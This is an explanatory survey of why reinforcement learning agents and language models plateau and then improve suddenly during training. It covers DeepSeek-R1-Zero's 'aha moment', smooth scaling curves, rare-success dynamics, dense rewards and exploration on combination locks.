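These are clear changes of policy, like those of the gridworld mouse, but the reward curve doesn't show them reliably. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a team's reward shows only how well it does against its current opponents. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock every box, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues therefore measured how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked. They plotted three individual runs as well as the mean, which avoids the averaging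 problem.

The opponents also make the delays harder to explain than in an ordinary single-agent task, where the problem stays the same while the agent is stuck. Seekers had no reason to use a ramp until the hiders had built a shelter, so part of the delay before seekers used ramps was the time hiders took to learn to build shelters.

The later strategies did not appear in every set-up. Agents trained with the two smallest batch sizes that Baker and colleagues tried never reached the stage of locking the ramps. Fewer strategies appeared when the playing area varied less.

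### When AlphaZero learned particular concepts

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tracks when individual chess concepts appeared in its network. The researchers saved copies of the network throughout training and tested them with probes, simple models trained to predict a concept from the network's internal activity. If a probe fails on early copies and succeeds on later ones, the concept became readable at some point between them. The probes recovered many human concepts, though often incompletely.

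A successful probe does not show that the agent uses the information. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studies a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex, and pairs probes with positions that test whether the agent can use a concept to win. The agent's results on those positions improved about halfway through training. One possible case of hidden progress involves the bridge, a pair of stones that the opponent cannot keep apart. The network seemed to hold information related to this concept earlier, but the agent could act on it only from about 60% of the way through training.

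Both studies are about when particular concepts appear, not about jumps in playing strength, which depends on many skills at once. At the end of training, the Hex agent still failed 25% of the tests designed to catch moves that could not affect the outcome.

### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known claim of a sudden change in a language model concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek created the model by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. During training, the model began to stop and re-examine its reasoning, often with the word "wait". This change became known as the "aha moment".

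*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tracks how often the model used ten words associated with reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", and describes a gradual five- to sevenfold increase over training. Only "wait" increased more abruptly. It was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. A jump in the use of a word need not coincide with a jump in accuracy.

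Other researchers soon disputed that the behaviour was new. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, tested on 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning, already wrote phrases such as "wait", "verify the problem" and even "Aha". R1-Zero did so more often, but its more reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) describes similar behaviour in a much smaller pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, though that model reflected far less often than a version fine-tuned on reasoning.

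A larger study, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from pretrained models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. In one run accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the trained model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that gain may be due to format, because the starting model did badly with the prompt template. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace "wait".

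Kou and colleagues also tracked the word through the training of OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage. It appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main part of pretraining, and 4.03 times after a later stage whose data included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised this to a peak of 17.0. But when the researchers applied their own version of GRPO to the same starting model, there was no similar increase. So reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a habit learned from earlier training data, depending on the recipe.

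This is strong evidence against treating "wait" as a sign that reinforcement learning has produced a new ability. It is weaker evidence about reflection in general, since a model can check its work without announcing it. Some ability may also change abruptly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that divide training into two stages. The model first gets better at individual steps, and its answers get shorter. It then slowly learns to connect the steps into a plan, and its answers get longer. On this view, the "aha moment" comes when the model has learned to use the words that steer a plan and can suddenly solve problems that require one. Testing this on R1-Zero would require accuracy on individual problems at checkpoints around step 8,000, because word counts don't show whether the model can solve them.

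### Runs that follow a smooth curve

Many large runs show no jump in average reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training language models, mostly on mathematics, and found that stable runs follow an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computing used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate at which the curve levels off. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the paper's preferred recipe, B was about 2. With that value, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes nine times as much computing, so the rise is gradual.

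Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict pass rates up to 100,000. The measured rates stayed close to the prediction. In three repeats of a shorter run, the estimated final level varied by only about 0.02.

Later work also found steady improvement. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that reward rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows a similar steady rise for a commercial model, both in single attempts and in pass@16. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted later performance well for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less reliably for coding and planning. Individual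 benchmarks were less stable than the average.

Muse Spark's behaviour also changed sharply during training while its overall accuracy rose smoothly. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on some tests the model's reasoning first grew longer, then became much shorter in what the company calls a phase transition, and then grew again.

A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes on single problems, because a large change on one question may barely affect the average over a benchmark. For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after it. About 13% of the later answers used an approach that was missing from the earlier ones. In one coding question, all 16 of the original answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search, a faster method. Sixteen samples are too few to show that an approach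 was new, and a comparison of answers from only before and after training cannot show how fast it spread.

HAS may jump while ScaleRL improves smoothly because of how much their test problems have in common. Khatri and colleagues measured ScaleRL's average pass rate on 1,000 varied problems. If the model learned each one abruptly but at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly. In HAS, the model lacked one skill that every puzzle required, so its performance on all of them improved together. The bouncing-ball problems were more varied than the HAS puzzles, but they all required code that handles collisions.

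The starting point differs too. Cheng and colleagues began with Qwen3-14B-Base, which solved about two thirds of a standard set of mathematics problems before any further training, according to tests by Kou and colleagues. Smooth curves from such runs are therefore weak evidence of what happens when nearly every attempt fails.

### Smooth rankings, uneven returns

Outside language models, whether progress looks smooth can depend on the choice of score. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with a wide range of computing budgets. In Craftax, the average return did not follow a simple curve, and predictions from smaller budgets were far off at larger ones.

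The researchers then replaced the return with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. They gave every agent the same 1,024 game levels, counted the agent with the higher return on each level as the winner, and calculated ratings from the results. The ratings rose steadily, by roughly 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in computing. When the researchers extended this trend to 100 times the largest computing budget used to fit it, it overestimated win rates by about 11%.

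Elo is smoother partly because it does not depend on the margin of victory. An agent that opens up a rich new part of the game gets no more credit for a win than one that scores a single extra point. Elo can therefore rise steadily while return jumps or strategy changes. In Craftax, agents with small computing budgets earned most of their reward by fighting enemies. Agents with about three times as much computing had learned to enter the dungeon and avoided fights. Each point on these curves is the end of a separate run, so the curves do not show how fast any one agent changed strategy. Zheng and colleagues connect the change to interference between skills, and doubt that a single scaling law can hold for all reinforcement learning tasks.

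### How common jumps are

Nobody seems to have counted jumps across a representative set of runs, so their frequency is unknown. The published cases can't be used to estimate it, because researchers chose many of them for being interesting. Sun and colleagues, for example, looked for problems that the starting model could not solve. They argue that ordinary benchmarks also contain a few such problems, but that the average mostly reflects the easier ones. In a large mixed training set, the model also trains on each hard problem less often, so it is less likely to succeed on it.

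The computing time these runs need adds to the bias. A 1,000-step run in DELTA took about three days on 16 high-end GPUs, so the 450 flat steps before the jump took more than a day. A team that did not expect a jump could reasonably have stopped. Papers rarely include runs abandoned during a flat stretch. They also rarely include runs that stay flat to the end, though PREPEND is an exception. Published results therefore make a jump after a long wait look more likely than it is. They may also miss jumps that would have come after an even longer wait.

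Studies of smooth scaling have the opposite bias. Khatri and colleagues generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, roughly the first 110 steps of the longest run, because this made the fits more stable. A plateau or jump in that period would therefore not worsen the fit. They also extended the recipes that had been stable in shorter trials. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses problems of intermediate difficulty for its fits. These choices are sensible for predicting the results of a large run, but they favour the conditions in which smooth progress is most likely.

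A fair count of sudden jumps and smooth improvements would start from a fixed list of tasks and models and include every run. It would also report the success probability at the start and a separate curve for each problem. Kou and colleagues' catalogue of 120 models does part of this, but for most of them it compares only the beginning and end of a training stage, so a sudden jump looks the same as a steady climb.

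## Rare success: why an untried behaviour is learned late

A policy that learns from its own attempts can reinforce a behaviour only after trying it and earning a reward, so its early progress depends heavily on its starting probability of success. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, learning is very slow at first. Each success makes the next one slightly more likely, so learning speeds up. This feedback alone can produce a long plateau followed by a sudden jump in performance.

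### Two actions, one parameter

Suppose an agent chooses again and again between two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other nothing. A single parameter θ sets the probability J of the right action:

J = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

J is also the expected return. Its slope with respect to θ is J(1 − J), which is small when J is near 0 or 1. A policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE changes θ in proportion to this slope, so dθ/dt = J(1 − J). Multiplying by the slope once more converts the change in θ into a change in J:

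dJ/dt = J²(1 − J)²

Supervised learning toward the right action raises log J instead of J. The slope of log J is 1 − J, which gives

dJ/dt = J(1 − J)²

The two equations differ by one factor of J, which comes from the coupling that Schaul and colleagues describe. Solving the equations gives the time each stretch of learning takes:

| Rise in success probability | Policy gradient | Supervised learning |
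|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 13 |

The learning rate sets the length of a time unit but does not affect the proportions within a column. An agent that starts at 0.1% and learns by policy gradient spends about 1,000 units below 10% and then 27 units climbing to 90%. The same smooth equation produces both the flat stretch and the rise.

While J is small, the policy-gradient equation is close to dJ/dt = J², with solution J(t) = 1/(1/J₀ − t), where J₀ is the starting value. Success takes 500 units of time to double from 0.1% to 0.2%, and reaches 1% after about 900. The wait before success becomes common is roughly 1/J₀, so an agent that starts with half the success probability waits twice as long. Supervised learning multiplies a small J by ten about every 2.3 units, however small it is.

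Supervised learning also wastes updates when the training budget is limited, but in a different way. *Planning to Learn* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares how supervised learning and the policy gradient spread their updates over many examples. The policy gradient gives an example with a 90% chance of success the same weight as one with a 10% chance. The supervised objective gives most weight to the examples furthest from success, including those that the remaining training cannot fix. If one example has a 50% chance of success and nine others cannot be learned in the remaining training, the one that could still be learned gets at most a tenth of the updates.

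The two-action curve has a single S shape, so it explains an initial flat stretch but not a later plateau. Adding a third action is enough to produce a plateau.

### A plateau with three actions

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studied an agent that chooses among actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent keeps a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the last layer of a language model. The policy gradient changes each score at a rate equal to

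(probability of the action) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

In one run, the policy started with a 1% probability of choosing the best action, 5% for the second-best and 94% for the worst, so the average reward was about 0.15. The score of the best action initially grew at a rate of 0.01 × 0.85, or about 0.009, and that of the second-best at 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.038. The policy therefore moved toward the second-best action first, and the probability of the best one fell. The policy took more than 7,000 updates to escape this plateau. When the starting probabilities of the best and second-best actions were swapped, it was close to optimal after 100 updates.

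In the slow run, the expected reward climbs to about 0.9, stays there, and rises again much later. During this plateau, the policy rarely tries the best action, which is only 0.1 better than the usual one, so the best action's score hardly changes. The updates used exact averages over all three actions instead of samples, so chance did not cause the plateau.

Mei and colleagues also proved that this method always converges to the best policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. But the bound on the error also contains 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If c is 1% instead of 10%, the bound at a given time is a hundred times larger. A companion paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), proved that this sensitivity to the starting point is unavoidable when a softmax policy follows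 the gradient of expected reward. It proposes a different function for turning scores into probabilities.

The wait can be far longer in tasks with many steps. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain of states in which an agent cannot learn the later choices until it has learned the earlier ones. The time to learn a state grows at least roughly as the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes about 32,000, and the state two places after that takes more than 5 million. This happens even with exact gradients and a policy that starts by choosing all actions equally often, so a reasonable starting policy does not guarantee a short wait. However, the researchers designed the chain as a worst case, and natural policy gradient, a method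 related to PPO, avoids the problem.

One remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy varied. Mei and colleagues showed that this bonus keeps the probability of every action above a fixed minimum, and that the error then shrinks exponentially. However, the policy settles slightly away from the best one, because the bonus also raises the probability of bad actions. Reducing the bonus later in training can correct this.

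*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains why a policy gets stuck. When a policy almost always picks one mediocre action, the worse actions it occasionally tries pull the average reward down, so the mediocre action looks better than average. Because the policy picks the mediocre action nearly every time, that action's score receives almost the full update, while the best action's score receives almost none. The paper's method, Delightful Policy Gradient, gives more weight to surprising successes and less to surprising failures. From the same bad start, it escaped far sooner than the standard method.

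The paper describes the escape time as logarithmic in how strongly the policy prefers the mediocre action to the best one, but the bound also includes a factor of 1/ε, where ε is the total probability of all actions except the mediocre one. The method removes the trap, but a policy that rarely tries anything else still takes a long time to switch to the best action. The proof also assumes separate scores for every situation. For situations that share parameters, as in any neural network, the paper gives an exact example in which the method settles on a poor policy. The method still beat the standard one on an image-labelling task.

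### When every attempt fails

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so many updates contain no information about a very rare behaviour and a few reinforce it strongly. As with pass@K, the chance of at least one success among N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.0001 and 768 attempts per step, as many as in the DELTA runs, one success is expected about every 13 steps. The timing is largely luck, with a 37% chance of no success in the first 13 steps and about a 5% chance of none in the first 40, so runs that differ only in their random seed can start improving at quite different times.

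GRPO gives a lone success in a group a large weight, but this doesn't make successes more frequent. As long as most groups contain no success, the average update is still proportional to p, so the J² equation holds with a different constant. Counting the groups that contain a success is useful during this period, because the mean reward can round to zero whether there is one success in ten steps or five.

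Groups with no success are common in ordinary training too. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the share of groups in which every attempt at a mathematics problem failed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 41.7% on MATH, a standard problem set, and 79.2% on DAPO-Math, a harder one. After a full pass through the training data with GRPO, the shares were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

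The policy may still change on these problems. Many training recipes penalise moving away from the starting model, and this penalty applies even when the rewards give no signal. Agrawal and colleagues warn that it can pull the model back and undo earlier learning on hard problems.

The learning algorithm affects how rare successes can be and still be useful. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) trained agents on a five-step task in which only a perfect sequence earned a positive reward, and mixed in perfect episodes at a controlled rate. It reports that PPO and another standard method needed about one perfect episode in 100 to make progress. Delightful Policy Gradient made progress with one in 1,000, though it still depends on some successes occurring.

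### Setting the starting probability

This account predicts that a model's starting success probability should largely decide what happens in a run of limited length. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the prediction by changing that probability directly. The task was to produce a particular film quotation word for word. They used three versions of each of four Qwen models: the original, one trained to give the quotation more often, and one trained to avoid it. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only the exact quotation, with a small deduction for extra text.

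| Model | Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Boosted | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Boosted | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Boosted | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Boosted | 8.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Original | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Original | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 0.00% | 0.00% |

All four suppressed versions began and ended at 0.00%. The original Qwen2-7B showed the expected pattern most clearly, staying flat for about 40 steps and then improving rapidly. Its boosted version, which started at 28.8%, improved immediately.

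Clay and colleagues count the run that ended at 10.0% as a failure, but it may have been close to a sudden rise. In the two-action equation, going from 0.48% to 10% takes about 205 time units, and going from 0.31% to 0.71% takes about 183. If the two runs were equally long, the same slow process could account for both results, and the run that ended at 10.0% would have needed only 27 more units to reach 90%. The comparison is rough because a quotation is a sequence of choices and the models differ in more than their starting probability.

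A model that scored zero may also still succeed occasionally. The researchers tested each model with 10,000 samples, so a result of 0.00% is compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.03%. At that probability, the equation gives a wait of more than 3,000 units, so a run that ends at zero may have been far too short.

Starting probability is only one influence on how much training helps. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a problem from AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The original model solved it 3.9% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen2-7B produced the quotation, but training with an all-or-nothing reward raised this only to 10.2%. One likely reason is that every successful quotation uses the same words, so each success reinforces the same choices, whereas correct solutions to a mathematics problem vary and most of their words have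 little to do with why the answer is right.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found an even sharper contrast between two checkpoints of the open model OLMo. Both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems and then received the same reinforcement learning. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Such a gap could partly come from how the successes are spread across problems. A model that always solves a few problems and never solves the rest has little to learn from, while one that solves each problem occasionally has much more.

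In another experiment, Mao and colleagues ruled out that explanation for a different pair of checkpoints by training an earlier and a later one on the same stored answers with the same randomly assigned rewards. The later checkpoint still improved more. It gained 13.7 percentage points with one set of answers and 4.5 with the other, while the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 and 0.6. Earlier training seems to leave some models closer to a skill than their success rate shows.

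### Sharpening or discovery

These results bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. If it can reinforce only what a model already does, it may never do so. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for this view by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@K. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

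Lucky guesses might have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they looked at 25 that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly probable under the original models. They concluded that after reinforcement learning, a model more reliably finds solutions it could already produce, but no longer finds some others. Training on answers written by a stronger model did add new solutions.

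The measurements are persuasive, but the rare-success mechanism suggests a narrower conclusion. A problem on which every attempt fails contributes nothing to training, so a standard run will mostly improve performance on problems the model can already solve. Results from such runs don't show what would happen if training were changed so that the model sometimes succeeded on the harder problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and proposes working up to hard problems through easier ones. The HAS puzzles in DELTA, which the model never solved before training, are a direct counterexample to the strong claim that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to solve problems it never solved before.

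"Sharpening" can also mean, more literally, making likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer without changing their order. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether this is enough. Their small Qwen model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems per attempt before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after. They then sharpened the original model by sampling answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This brought no consistent gain on AIME, though it helped somewhat on easier problems.

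Next, they let the original model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

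So the original model could already carry out most of each solution, but it usually made the wrong choice at a few points. This helps explain how a small change can produce a jump. If a solution depends on several of these choices, the success rate rises steeply as the model becomes more likely to get each one right, as in the 20-step task. Whether the result counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one is then partly a matter of definition.

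Much of the dispute concerns problems with a pass@K of zero, and people often infer too much from that number. If 128 attempts all fail, the true success probability could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 28% chance of showing no success in 128 attempts. Training also involves far more attempts than a test. If the success probability is 0.0001, a test of 128 attempts will almost certainly show no successes, but 1,000 training steps with 768 attempts each should produce about 77, even if the model never improves.

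Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of samples (K), even random text would eventually contain the right solution. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a solution is probable enough for the available training to find it than whether it is possible at all. The test settings can also affect the answer. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 95% of the probability. Their test therefore could not produce a solution that needs a token outside that set, but training that samples from all tokens could still find it.

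### Denser rewards

A dense reward gives partial credit for partial progress, so a policy can learn from attempts that fail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) notes that a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% it carries about 0.08 bits on average, and at 0.1% about 0.01, although the attempt may be more than 10,000 tokens long. A graded score can carry more information, but it is unclear how much of the extra information a model can use.

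*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) compares dense and sparse rewards in a simple mathematical model. With a dense reward, the pull toward the target grows with the distance from it. With a sparse reward, learning on average follows the slope of a bell curve centred on the target, while another term pulls the parameters back toward zero. Four standard deviations from the centre, the slope is about 0.2% of its maximum, so the pull toward zero easily outweighs it.

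Clay and colleagues found large gains from partial credit. When they scored the quotation by how many characters separated the model's text from the target, the original Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the all-or-nothing reward. For the AIME problem, they had a larger model check each solution for five intermediate steps. The original model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% without partial credit.

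This is evidence that partial credit speeds up the learning of rare behaviour. It is weaker evidence for their conclusion that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows, because a model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time would very probably solve it at least once in 128 attempts. On either task, the versions that began at 0.00% also ended at 0.00% with the dense reward. The five steps came from a known solution to the one problem the model trained on, so the reward contained information that a trainer wouldn't have for an unsolved problem.

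The suppressed model's run on the AIME problem shows how partial credit can mislead. The model's average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer, 117. Completing all five steps earned 0.6, and so did answering 118, which counts one solution twice. The model had apparently collected nearly all the available partial credit and become stuck at the last step, so the plateau now covered only that step instead of the whole problem.

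If every step earns the same credit, a model may learn to do the first few and stop, because going further risks a mistake for little extra reward. To try to prevent this, Clay and colleagues gave later steps more credit than earlier ones and penalised solutions that went round in circles. In the quotation task, the boosted Qwen3-1.7B matched the target less often with the dense reward than with the all-or-nothing one, probably because a near miss already earned almost the full reward.

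For most problems nobody has a list of correct intermediate steps, so researchers train a second model, a *process reward model*, to score each step. Agrawal and colleagues found that when a policy trains directly on these scores, they can rise while the share of correct answers stays flat. Their own method uses the process reward model only when every attempt in a group has failed, and compares steps within the group instead of rewarding high scores directly. It raised average accuracy on six tests by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one. The process reward model was least reliable on the hardest problems. On DAPO-Math, where about four in five groups contained no success and partial credit was most needed, it gave low scores to many correct solutions.

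## Exploring the state space and the change of policy that follows

An agent's chance of success depends partly on how it moves through the task's states, so better exploration can shorten a plateau. A common informal explanation of jumps is that the agent explores until it has seen enough, then changes its policy. This explanation combines three claims, which differ in what must happen just before the jump.

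| Version | Event just before the jump | What would bring the jump forward |
|---|---|---|
| First reward | The agent reaches the reward for the first time | Starting the agent close to the goal |
| Coverage | The agent has visited most of the relevant states and turns from exploring to exploiting | Faster exploration, even with no reward available |
| Schedule | The training program cuts random actions at a preset time | An earlier cut |

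### A lock that resets

The first-reward version is easiest to study with a combination lock, in which the agent chooses between two actions at each of n positions. The correct action moves it to the next position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward only for choosing correctly at the last position.

Let Eₙ be the average number of steps that an agent choosing at random needs to open the lock. It first has to get through n − 1 positions and then make one more choice. Half the time that choice is wrong and it has to start again, so

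Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ

With E₀ = 0, this gives Eₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. Ten positions take 2,046 steps on average and twenty take about 2.1 million.

Until the agent first receives a nonzero reward, policy-gradient updates are zero, as *Curious Explorer* (2021) notes for a chain of states. An agent that estimates the value of each action does change during this time, but not helpfully. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that training gradually pushes a network's small random estimates toward zero.

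How long an agent takes to open the twenty-position lock depends mostly on luck. About 5% of agents open it within 110,000 steps, and another 5% need more than 6 million. An agent that has already failed for 2 million steps still needs about 2.1 million more on average. The agent therefore makes no hidden progress during the plateau, and the jumps should come at widely different times in different runs.

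An agent that remembers which choices sent it back needs far fewer steps, because it makes at most one mistake per position. After each mistake it walks back to where it was. For n positions, this takes n + n(n + 1)/4 steps on average, or 125 for twenty positions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a similar lock to show that an algorithm that does not adapt its exploration has to guess the whole combination at once.

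Remembering helps only if the agent can recognise a position when it returns to it. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) applies this point to language models, which usually treat the whole history of their actions as the current state. A lock with only twenty positions allows about a million sequences of twenty choices. The paper argues for giving the model a compact state that contains everything relevant to what happens next, so that the number of states grows in proportion to the length of the task.

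Experiments with deep agents show the same difficulty. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested several agents on a lock that reversed the effect of an action 10% of the time and added random noise to the observations. On the longer locks, PPO never collected a reward. With a novelty bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar observations, it succeeded after a large number of episodes. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used an even harder lock with 100 steps and ten actions, where random search finds the best reward with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, too low for a first success by chance in any realistic amount of training.

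### R-max, an algorithm with a built-in switch

The coverage version describes some algorithms exactly, such as *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). An R-max agent keeps a table of what each action does in each state. Every entry starts as unknown, and the agent assumes that an unknown action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. It then works out the best plan under these assumptions and follows it.

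The optimism makes the agent explore, because the best plan leads toward unknown actions unless a plan using only known actions is about as good. Once the agent has tried an action in a state m times, it marks that state-action pair as known, replaces the optimistic assumption with the transitions and reward it observed, and recomputes the plan. The m-th try can therefore change the agent's behaviour in many states at once.

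On the resetting lock, one visit per action is enough, because each action always has the same effect. R-max then opens the twenty-position lock within 230 steps. Its return stays at zero until then, although its table fills steadily. Even after opening the lock, the agent may not turn to exploitation immediately. It may first go back to try a few remaining actions, because it still assumes that they give the maximum reward.

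An earlier algorithm, E3, switches explicitly from exploring to using what it has learned. According to Brafman and Tennenholtz, it explores for as long as it can learn efficiently, then computes the best policy from its model and follows it. R-max has no separate step for this switch. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, R-max comes close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

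The guarantee requires a very large m. For a task with 20 states, a planning horizon of 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error bound of 0.1, their formula gives about 4 trillion visits per entry. A much smaller m can work in practice, but without the guarantee. Rao and Whiteson add that R-max often performs poorly because it explores randomly within a state until it has learned that state's entries.

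### Deep agents and preset schedules

Ordinary deep agents have no such switch. They do not count visits, and most have no separate plan to recompute. Each update changes the network's parameters slightly, and because all states share those parameters, it also affects behaviour in states the agent has not visited recently. A novelty bonus usually fades gradually as observations become familiar. Behaviour can still change abruptly, without a coverage threshold to trigger it, if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, because a small update can reverse the order of two close estimates.

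Many deep agents use ε-greedy exploration and lower ε, the probability of a random action, on a preset schedule. Lowering ε can raise the score without any learning, as in the earlier 20-step example. Such a jump comes at the same point in every run, moves when the researcher moves the schedule, and disappears if the researcher evaluates every checkpoint without random actions.

A schedule can also prevent a jump. Suppose an agent acts at random on the twenty-position lock for a million steps, and then ε falls from 1 to 0.1. The chance that it has opened the lock by then is 38%. If it hasn't, and its preferred action is wrong at half the positions, its chance of opening the lock in one attempt falls from about one in a million to about 6 in 100 trillion. The run will almost certainly stay flat, even with more training at that setting.

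### How value spreads backwards

After the first reward, an agent may still need many successes before it behaves differently at the start of the task. Many algorithms estimate the *value* of each state, the expected return from there on, by moving the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. After the first success, only the state just before the reward gains value. The state before that can gain value only at a later update, and so on back to the start.

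*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) gives the exact result for an algorithm that knows the task and updates every state at once. After k updates, a state d steps from a goal worth B has the value

γ^(d−1) · B if d ≤ k, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that starts D steps from the goal and always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value has no guidance until update D. It then takes a shortest path. Its success jumps in a single update, although value has been spreading toward the start at a constant pace.

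Learning from experience is slower. Suppose an agent repeatedly walks the same path to an undiscounted reward of 1, and each visit moves a state's value one tenth of the way toward the value of the next state. After k walks, the value of the state d steps from the reward equals the chance of getting at least d heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.

| Steps from the reward | Walks until value reaches 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
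|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| 6 | 33 | 57 | 91 |
| 12 | 80 | 117 | 164 |

The value of the state next to the reward rises fastest on the first walk. The value of a state twelve steps away stays below 0.1 for 79 walks, then takes about another 79 to reach 0.9. The backward spread of value from the reward therefore explains a delay in improvement better than it explains a sudden jump.

How abruptly the policy changes depends on how it uses the values. If every alternative has a value of exactly zero, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action changes its choice twelve steps from the reward after only twelve walks, when the value there is a trillionth of the reward. With the same values, an agent that chooses more randomly between similar values changes later and more gradually.

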